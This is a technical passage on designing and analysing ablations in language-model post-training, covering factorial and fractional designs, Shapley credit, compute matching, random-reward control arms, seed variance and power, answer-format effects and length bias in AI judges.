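Swapping one loss for another is often the most practical way to compare them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) replaces DPO with SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, and keeps the base model and preference data fixed. SimPO raised the average score by 5.2 points over the SFT model, about a point less than DPO. This suggests that most of the gain did not depend on choosing DPO over SimPO. The comparison doesn't show how either loss would perform on other data.

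Developers also often add ingredients one at a time and report the gain at each step. These gains always sum to the total, so the accounting looks complete, but each gain depends on the ingredients added before it. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) describes a model for dialogue games trained with SFT and then three phases of DPO. In the training that led to the submitted model, the second phase lowered the main score by 1.31 points and the third raised it by 3.00. In a controlled repetition on one machine, the second phase raised the score by 1.34 points and the third lowered it by 2.07. Two runs of the first phase with the same settings differed by only 0.36 points, so chance in a single phase may not explain the reversals, although two runs are little evidence.

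### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer has new data and a new loss, and trains all four combinations:

| | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50 | 51 |
| New data | 56 | 60 |

Adding one ingredient at a time credits the data with 6 points and the loss with 1, which leaves 3 of the 10 points unexplained. Leaving one out credits the data with $60 - 51 = 9$ and the loss with $60 - 56 = 4$, or 13 points in total. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The new data are worth 6 points to someone who uses the old loss and 9 to someone who uses the new one. The difference between these figures is the interaction:

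$$60 - 56 - 51 + 50 = 3.$$

Adding one at a time gives these 3 points to neither ingredient, and leaving one out gives them to both.

For credits that sum to 10, the developer can average over the two orders of upgrading the recipe. If the data come first, they earn 6 and the loss earns 4. If the loss comes first, it earns 1 and the data earn 9. The averages are 7.5 for the data and 2.5 for the loss. These are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. With $k$ ingredients, let $v(S)$ be the score when the ingredients in the set $S$ have their new settings and the rest have their old ones. The credit of ingredient $i$ is

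$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $k$ ingredients. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the ingredients in $S$ come before $i$. "Order" here means the order of the imagined upgrades, and has nothing to do with whether SFT runs before DPO.

The Shapley value divides an interaction between two ingredients equally, so in this example each gets 1.5 of the 3 points. That is a convention for sharing credit, and it hides how large the interaction was. Three very different sets of scores give the same credits:

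| Old data, old loss | New data only | New loss only | Both new | Data credit | Loss credit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 51 | 60 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 50 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 60 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15 |

In the bottom row, a developer who can't get the new data should avoid the new loss, which lowers the score by 5 points on its own. Readers can't tell this from its Shapley value of 2.5, so a report of Shapley values should include the underlying scores.

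Interactions are also harder to measure than individual effects. If each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated interaction in a single two-by-two experiment has a standard error of 2 points, because it combines four noisy scores. An estimate of 3 points would then be weak evidence that an interaction exists.

Some real interactions are much larger. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to test hypotheses, using SFT, reinforcement learning by DAPO (a relative of GRPO), both or neither. On the easier problems, under strict scoring and with one attempt, the model scored 36.3 with neither stage, 30.2 with SFT alone, 44.4 with reinforcement learning alone and 65.7 with both. SFT lowered the score by 6.1 points when used alone but raised it by 21.3 when reinforcement learning followed. Someone who tested only SFT would probably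 have dropped it. The interaction is 27.4 points on these problems but only 4.3 on the harder ones for the same four models, so it also depends on the benchmark.

### What a fractional design gives up

A full factorial design for three ingredients needs eight models. A developer could instead train half of them: one with only the new data, one with only the new loss, one with only the new algorithm, and one with all three. To estimate the effect of the data, the developer subtracts the average score of the two models without the new data from the average of the two with it.

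Suppose the new data really have no effect, while the new loss and algorithm do nothing alone but add 8 points together. The models score 50, 50, 50 and 58. The estimated effect of the data is

$$\frac{50 + 58}{2} - \frac{50 + 50}{2} = 4,$$

so useless data get credit for 4 points. In these four runs, the effect of the data is impossible to distinguish from the interaction between the loss and the algorithm.

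Fractional designs, which test only some of the possible combinations, separate individual effects better when there are more ingredients. With five ingredients, 16 well-chosen runs out of the possible 32 confound each ingredient's effect only with the interaction among the other four, which is usually small. These designs are therefore useful for screening many ingredients, but a developer who suspects that two of them interact should train all four combinations of those two.

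### What "everything else equal" can mean

The design also needs to specify how long to train each model and how to choose its settings. Two methods can be matched on examples, training steps or compute, but usually not on all three. By a common rule of thumb, running a response through a model takes one unit of compute and computing the weight changes takes two more. SFT then needs three units per example. DPO needs eight per pair, six to train on the two responses and two to run both through the reference model. For the same number of examples, DPO therefore uses about 2.7 times as much compute as SFT.

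Comparing methods at equal training steps or at equal compute can change which one scores higher. Suppose method X scores 60 after 1,000 steps and method Y scores 57. If each step of Y uses a third as much compute, Y can train for 3,000 steps with the same compute and might reach 62, which would put it ahead of X. A team limited by the price of human labels may care most about comparing methods on equal numbers of examples, while one that rents its hardware may care more about equal compute.

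When an ablation adds a training stage, it is easy to miss that the models being compared have received different amounts of training. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a paraphrase-detection model reached 89.87% accuracy with SFT alone and 90.05% when DPO followed. Both versions had nine epochs of SFT, but the second also had five epochs of DPO. A tenth epoch in the SFT run brought no improvement, which makes extra training a less likely explanation for the gain, but a control with five more epochs of SFT would have tested this directly. The 0.18-point gain could also be due to chance.

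Researchers can also compare models' scores at the same KL divergence from the reference model. This prevents a method from scoring higher merely because its settings let the model move further.

Equal tuning effort is perhaps the most neglected kind of equality, because a shared learning rate looks fair even when it suits only one method. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists separate rates for each method and model. For OLMo-7B-SFT, it gives $10^{-7}$ for SimPO and $10^{-6}$ for N-DPO, a version of DPO with normalised rewards. Relying on published defaults instead of tuning is also risky. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, and found that the recommended rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ badly damaged mathematical performance. ORPO did best at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, one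 sixteenth of that rate. An experiment at the recommended rate would therefore have made the loss look much worse than it was.

The same problem affects comparisons of data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At the lower of two similar learning rates, the original data gave the better model, and at the higher one the stricter version did. An approximation for a single training step suggests why. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_D$ the gradient on dataset $D$, and $g_{\text{val}}$ and $H$ the gradient and curvature of the validation loss, the validation loss changes by about

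$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_D + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_D^{\top} H g_D.$$

The first term measures how well the data move the model in a useful direction, and it dominates when the learning rate $\eta$ is small. The curvature term grows with $\eta^2$, so a larger learning rate can change which dataset performs best. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should compare each dataset at its own best settings, because that is how developers will use it.

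The number of trials is a rough measure of tuning effort. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tries seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO, then four learning rates for the two best settings of each. That makes 15 trials for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which is fairly even. The ranges in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* allow three values of β for DPO and 15 combinations of settings for N-DPO, at one learning rate each. N-DPO has an extra setting to tune, but more trials also mean more chances of a lucky run. If all settings were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 15 runs would beat the best of three by about 0.45 points on average.

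The runs being compared must also be evaluated in the same way. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) warns readers to compare scores only within a single table, because its alignment ablations use intermediate checkpoints, earlier versions of the test suite and different AI judges from the main results.

### Control arms and "Spurious Rewards"

A control arm is a run that follows the same procedure as the treated run but lacks the ingredient being tested. If the treated run continues training on new preference pairs, the control could train for the same number of steps on old ones. If the ingredient is a data filter, the control could train on a random sample of the unfiltered data, equal in size to the filtered set. Comparing the treated model only with its starting point attributes all the effects of further training to the ingredient.

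Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how large this error can be. They trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and changed only the rule for awarding a reward of 1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark, the gains were:

| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
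| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Without the random-reward arm, a reader would attribute the whole gain to feedback about correct answers. On AIME 2025, a contest whose problems postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

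The result varied greatly by model family. Shao and colleagues connect this to "code reasoning", the habit of writing Python in an answer without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses, and was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made untrained models begin every response with a sentence announcing a solution in Python:

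| Model | MATH-500 before | Responses with Python | Change with forced Python opening | Training with spurious rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0% | +15.0 | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2% | −19.4 | Clear gains with incorrect and format rewards |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0% | −21.6 | Little gain or a loss |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 0% | −1.2 | Roughly flat |
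| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0% | −2.8 | Loss with incorrect and format rewards |

The intervention partly supports the explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When a response also had to avoid Python to earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward kept its full gain on MATH-500.

It is also odd that random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, because GRPO compares the responses in a group, and with random rewards the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule creates a bias towards what the model already tends to do. Their runs without clipping did not improve steadily, though individual seeds rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects this explanation and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, arguing that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that a random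 reward could reinforce.

Contamination could also explain the gains from spurious rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But neither contamination nor code reasoning explains every case. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards improved a Llama model on two reasoning tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, where it almost never used code.

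Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model cannot have memorised. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective data. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and each then trained on both sets with the same random rewards, 16 times per combination. This is a two-by-two design that separates the starting model from the responses it learns from:

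| Source of the responses | Mean gain of the pretraining checkpoint | Mean gain of the mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical responses and rewards, so response quality cannot fully explain the gains. The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained another checkpoint, which started at 20.5%. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, no evaluation exceeded 23%.

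The best runs can be misleading, though. One run of the mid-training checkpoint ended at 80.0%, but the mean gain in its group was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces information about correct answers, which random rewards are supposed to exclude. The mean change after ordinary training with random rewards also varied widely, from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve mid-training checkpoints.

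The untrained model also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could account for some of the claimed gains without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. An ablation of reinforcement learning should therefore include an arm that changes only the prompt.

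Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, which may differ between models. Whatever the mechanism, supporting any claim that a new reward improves reasoning requires control runs with an uninformative reward on more than one model family.

### A treated run and a control run with identical data

The OLMo 2 study in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* is a good example of strict control. It examines whether a trained model reveals which documents it was trained on. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert into OLMo 2 1B's mid-training data. The control was the Allen Institute for AI's official run, which used the same seed and the same data in the same order, except for the 0.197% of text segments that the inserted documents replaced.

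The researchers then took both models through SFT, DPO and two stages of reinforcement learning. At every stage, both models were trained on byte-identical tokenised datasets, in the same order and with the same seeds. The configurations differed only in the starting model, names and file locations. The researchers tuned the control themselves instead of using the institute's published instruction-tuned version, which would have introduced other differences, including the way SFT combined token losses.

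The documents held out by the coin flip also became more probable under the treated model, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), probably because the model had trained on similar documents. The researchers therefore subtracted each held-out document's gain from that of its inserted partner. The remaining effect was 0.0221 nats per token after mid-training and 0.0196, or 89% of that, after the full instruction tuning. Without the subtraction, the mid-training estimate would have been about twice as large.

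To gauge chance variation, the researchers compared two official runs with different seeds. On text that neither run had seen, the two models differed by only 0.0001 nats on average.

Some differences between the arms remained. Mid-training used 16 processors for the treated model and 256 for the control, with different implementations of attention. The reinforcement learning stages used identical prompts, but the training text differed because each model generated its own responses. The researchers found that their training code ignored one loss coefficient in the configuration file and used a value ten times higher. Logs and code are therefore better evidence of what ran than a published configuration, which is good evidence of what the developers intended.

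### Small trial runs

Few teams can afford a factorial design at full size, so they run ablations on small models and assume the results hold for large ones. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption for 23 pretraining data recipes. They compared small models with target models of up to a billion parameters, which were tuned separately for each recipe. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models' results across recipes was below 0.75. Choosing a recipe this way could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25.

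To fix this, they trained the small models at a learning rate between ten and a hundred times lower than usual. The rank correlation then rose above 0.92 for all three small models. At such rates, the first term of the approximation above dominates, and the ranking mostly reflects how well each dataset matches the validation data. They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, a simplified kind of neural network.

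It's unclear how far this applies to instruction tuning. The experiments cover a single pass through pretraining data, whereas SFT often repeats its data and starts from a model that already has many skills. A very low learning rate might also leave such a model almost unchanged. The remedy is for ranking datasets, and there is no reason to expect it to work for ranking losses, whose order can reverse with model size.

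A small model may also lack the behaviour that the ingredient acts on. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps, while the 7B model improved within 50. A short trial on the smaller model would not have shown the effect. Before relying on small runs, a developer should repeat at least one important comparison at an intermediate size and check that the effect has the same direction and roughly the same magnitude.

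### A checklist for published ablations

- **Base model:** Both arms start from the same checkpoint, and the main result holds for more than one model family.
- **Difference:** The paper lists everything that changed, including response authors, token counts, the loss average and the software version.
- **Design:** The claim matches the runs. Adding an ingredient to the old recipe does not show that the new recipe needs it.
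- **Interactions:** If the paper divides credit between ingredients, it reports the score of every combination behind that division.
- **Budget:** The paper states whether it matched examples, steps, compute or KL divergence, and the verdict survives another reasonable choice.
- **Tuning:** Each method had its own search for a learning rate and other settings, with a similar number of trials, and the best values do not lie at the edge of the range.
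- **Controls:** One arm received the same amount of training without the active ingredient, and the untrained model had a suitable prompt.
- **Selection:** The researchers chose checkpoints and settings without using the final test, and they report averages over seeds as well as the best run.
- **Evaluation:** All scores in a comparison come from the same prompts, output limits, answer extraction and judge.
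- **Scale:** A claim about large models rests on at least one comparison near that size.

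## Measuring the difference: seeds, answer format and judges

Even a carefully designed ablation produces scores that partly reflect chance. Suppose a model scores 62 with new training data and 60 with the old. The new data may have improved the model's skill, but the 2-point gain could also come from chance or from a change in how the model writes its answers.

### Three sources of noise

Retraining with a different seed gives a slightly different model. At test time, the model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. The test also contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and an equally good set of other questions would have given a different score.

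A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a test with $n$ questions, one answer per question and average accuracy $p$. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 2.7 points either way.

This figure combines two of the three sources. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, then

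$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from answer sampling. In one of Miller's examples, the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. The table applies this example to 1,319 questions with $K$ answers each, and also includes $m$ training runs whose scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$.

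| Source | Standard error | Example, in points | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | $\tau/\sqrt{m}$ | 0.9 with τ = 2 and five runs | More training runs |
| Answer sampling | $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]/(nK)}$ | 1.1 with one answer each, 0.4 with ten | More answers per question |
| Choice of questions | $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)/n}$ | 0.8 | More questions; pairing |

These formulas assume independent questions. The reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for the dependence between them tripled the standard error. He also warns against making sampling less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between questions.

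### Pairing questions across models

If two models each have the standard error above (1.38 points before rounding) and answer separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.38^2 + 1.38^2}$, or about 1.95 points. If they answer the same questions, the researcher can compare them question by question, which cancels out difficulty that affects both models.

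Say that only model A is right on 242 of the 1,319 questions, only model B is right on 198, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. A leads by 44 questions, or 3.3 points. The paired standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{242 + 198 - 44^2/1319}}{1319} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.4 points. Without pairing it would run from −0.5 to 7.2, and the same lead would not be statistically significant.

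Pairing can't remove the noise from answer sampling, so it works best combined with averaging over several answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. With neither technique, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 8 points with either technique and to between 2 and 4 with both. If a paper reports no paired analysis, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score.

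### "A Sober Look" at small benchmarks

Many claims about reasoning rest on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores on AIME 2024 and the 40-problem AMC 2023 often differed by ten points or more between runs. One model's AIME 2024 score also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware. Changing the evaluation software lowered another model's score from 22.2 to 17.7.

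They then retested published models with one software setup, sampling settings tuned for each model, and ten runs on each small benchmark. Open-RS2, whose developers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, scored 31.3 on AIME 2024, against 28.7 for its starting model. This 2.6-point lead has a standard error of 2.9 points, calculated from the standard deviations between runs. Of the models trained from the same starting model, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks. Its lead on AIME 2024 was 8.3 points, with a standard error of 2.6.

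Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. This accounts for randomness in answer sampling, but every run uses the same 30 problems and the same trained model. The retest therefore shows how these models do on these problems, but not whether repeating DeepScaleR's training would produce the gain again.

### How much retraining moves a score

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between training sets before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. This range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but three runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of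 2.3 to 27.7.

Results varied less in three other experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with reinforcement learning, *PRIOR* (2026) applied GRPO to a vision-language model after SFT on two datasets, and *SD-Search* (2026) trained models to use a search engine.

| Experiment | Condition | Seeds | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT in Greek | 3 | 4.4 |
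| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B model | 3 | about 0.7–1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B model | 3 | up to about 0.5 |
| *PRIOR* | First SFT dataset | 3 | 1.1 |
| *PRIOR* | Second SFT dataset | 3 | 0.2 |
| *SD-Search* | Tests with over 3,000 questions | 5 | 0.6–1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | Test with 125 questions | 5 | 2.2–2.8 |

A developer therefore can't reuse a standard deviation from another project. The standard deviation can differ even between the two arms of one comparison, as in *PRIOR*, so both arms need several seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. The standard deviation also varies by task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), it was 3.6 points over five seeds on one language task and 0.3 on another.

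A statistically significant gain on the test questions can still be seed noise. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples improved the score by 0.010, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. All of these models used seed 42. With three new seeds, the average score barely changed with training size. *What Broke & Why* considers a single seed enough for measurements such as training speed, but not for a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning.

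### How many seeds an ablation needs

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. With five seeds per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $2\sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.26$ points. For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 2.31 standard errors, or 2.9 points. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the true effect is exactly 2.9 points, the experiment misses it about half the time. For 80% power, the true effect must be about 4 points.

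For larger experiments, a simple formula gives the number of seeds per arm needed to detect a difference $\Delta$:

$$m \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\tau}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With $\tau = 2$ and $\Delta = 1$, this gives 63 seeds, and the exact calculation gives 64.

| Seeds per arm | Smallest true difference found 80% of the time |
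|---|---|
| 3 | about 6 points |
| 5 | 4 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 1.8 points |
| 64 | 1 point |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation with their standard deviation of 4.4 and a stricter 90% power. They would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources to run.

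Instead they pooled 15 existing runs. The six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and the nine that had gone through a second phase mixing in ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. A permutation test, which reassigns the group labels in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one, gave $p = 0.0008$. But the runs also used different versions of the training data. Reassigning labels only among runs that used the same version left 16 possible arrangements and raised $p$ to 0.125. The result is suggestive, but an experiment designed in advance to balance the data versions across groups would be more convincing.

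### "Not significant" and "no effect"

Suppose removing an ingredient changes the average score by 0.5 points, with five seeds per arm and the same 2-point standard deviation. The 95% interval runs from −2.4 to +3.4 points. The result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a 3-point effect, which most developers would care about.

To show that an ingredient makes no important difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 1 point. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss of that size. At the 5% level, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. Here the interval runs from −1.9 to +2.9, so the test does not establish equivalence. Even if the true difference were zero, the researcher would need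 about 70 seeds per arm to have an 80% chance of passing.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the null test finds a difference, something is wrong with the measurement.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who compares 20 ineffective DPO variants with plain DPO at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery, if the tests are independent. Holm's correction controls this risk. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/20, the next no higher than 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant, which suits a first screening of many ingredients.

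*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested 20 combinations of an AI judge and a method for reducing bias. Five had p-values below 0.05, and three of these remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fourth smallest p-value, 0.004, was above its corrected threshold of 0.05/17, or 0.0029. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such analyses, applies the correction to every pair of models, including any that a researcher might prefer not to report.

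Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't account for a source of noise that the tests leave out. *RealGuard* (2026) reports significant gains at three model sizes after Holm's correction, based on three seeds each. But its tests treat the competing model's score as fixed, even though that model's training also depended on a seed.

### Scores that rise because of answer format

A strict parser accepts only answers in the requested form, such as a last line reading "The answer is C", and counts the rest as wrong. The score is then

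$$\text{score} = P(\text{accepted}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}).$$

If a model answers in the required format 70% of the time and 80% of those answers are correct, it scores 56%. If training raises the share of correctly formatted answers to 95% and their accuracy stays at 80%, the score rises to 76%, although the model may be no better at the task.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's tuned Qwen model scored 83.3 on mathematics, against 92.9 for the model they started from, but 18% of its responses lacked the requested last line. Among responses that included the line, the scores were 95.8 and 96.0. This suggests that most of the loss came from formatting, but doesn't prove it, because a model may omit the line more often on problems it finds hard, and excluding those responses would inflate its score.

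Lenient parsers make errors too. An earlier version of one study's scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in a response, so a model that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong could be marked wrong. On one test, this created a false lead of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model, whose responses were shorter.

Repeating the questions in a different answer format is a stronger check. All twelve fine-tuned models had seemed worse at commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The letter-only format didn't work for logic problems. It pushed the original model below chance, presumably because the model needed to write out its reasoning.

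### Longer working

Training can also raise a score by making the model write out more steps. If the starting model scores as well as the trained one when the prompt asks for step-by-step working, training has changed its default behaviour more than its ability. A fair comparison therefore asks both models for step-by-step working and allows them enough output tokens to finish. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a tight limit on output tokens lowered accuracy, especially on long problems.

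In the same study, longer responses were more often wrong, even well below the token limit. Hard problems probably cause both the length and the errors, so plotting accuracy against response length doesn't show whether the token limit lowers accuracy.

A more informative test gives each model several attempts and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 with ten. Its training seems to have made it more reliable on problems the starting model could already sometimes solve. The lead of s1.1-7B, a model tuned with SFT, grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points, which suggests it could solve additional problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so neither pattern is certain.

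### Length bias in AI judges

For open-ended questions, developers often have another language model choose the better of two responses. Soumik wrote pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long but no better, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter) to +1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with 50 pairs these scores can't be reliably distinguished from zero. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with markdown headings and lists to plain prose with the same content.

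Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including several of the same models. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01. But they used a single set of judging instructions and existing response pairs, in which length and quality vary together. A judge can show no overall correlation on such pairs and still favour padding when the content is equal. Soumik's test is more relevant to ablations, because preference training can lengthen responses without improving them.

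Judges also add noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, included the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt in the error calculation, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this error if one judge with one prompt assesses them all. Repeating the judgements doesn't either. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, yet strongly favoured responses in one position.

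### Length-controlled win rates and their limits

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares a model's responses with a baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what share the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fit the judge's verdicts with

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{models}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta_{\text{len}}/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

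where $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in length and $s$ its standard deviation. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

Controlling for length removes much of the benefit of padding. One GPT-4 model's raw win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers, but its length-controlled win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the win rates' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

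It can also remove too much. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared both rates with human judgements of three styles of GPT-4 answer:

| Style | Human win rate | Raw AI win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

Here the raw rate is closer to human opinion in every row. The longer answers probably contained more of what people wanted, and a statistical correction can't easily separate that from padding. The paper proposes comparing each response with a baseline response of similar length, which brought the AI and human win rates within about a point of each other. The corrected rate can also be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length instruction raised one model's length-controlled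 rate from 23% to 29%. An ablation scored by a judge should therefore report the raw rate, the corrected rate and the average response length.

### Checks that separate format from capability

A gain in format can be valuable in itself, for instance to a developer whose software has to read the answers. But it is poor evidence that training improved mathematics or reasoning. These checks need no retraining:

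| Check | Result that points to format or style | Result that points to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Grade both models' saved responses with a strict and a lenient parser, and read the cases where the two disagree | The gain shrinks under the lenient parser | The gain stays the same |
| Show the starting model examples of the required format | It catches up | It stays behind |
| Put the same questions in another answer format | The gain disappears | The gain carries over |
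| Ask both models for step-by-step working, with ample room | The scores converge | The tuned model still leads |
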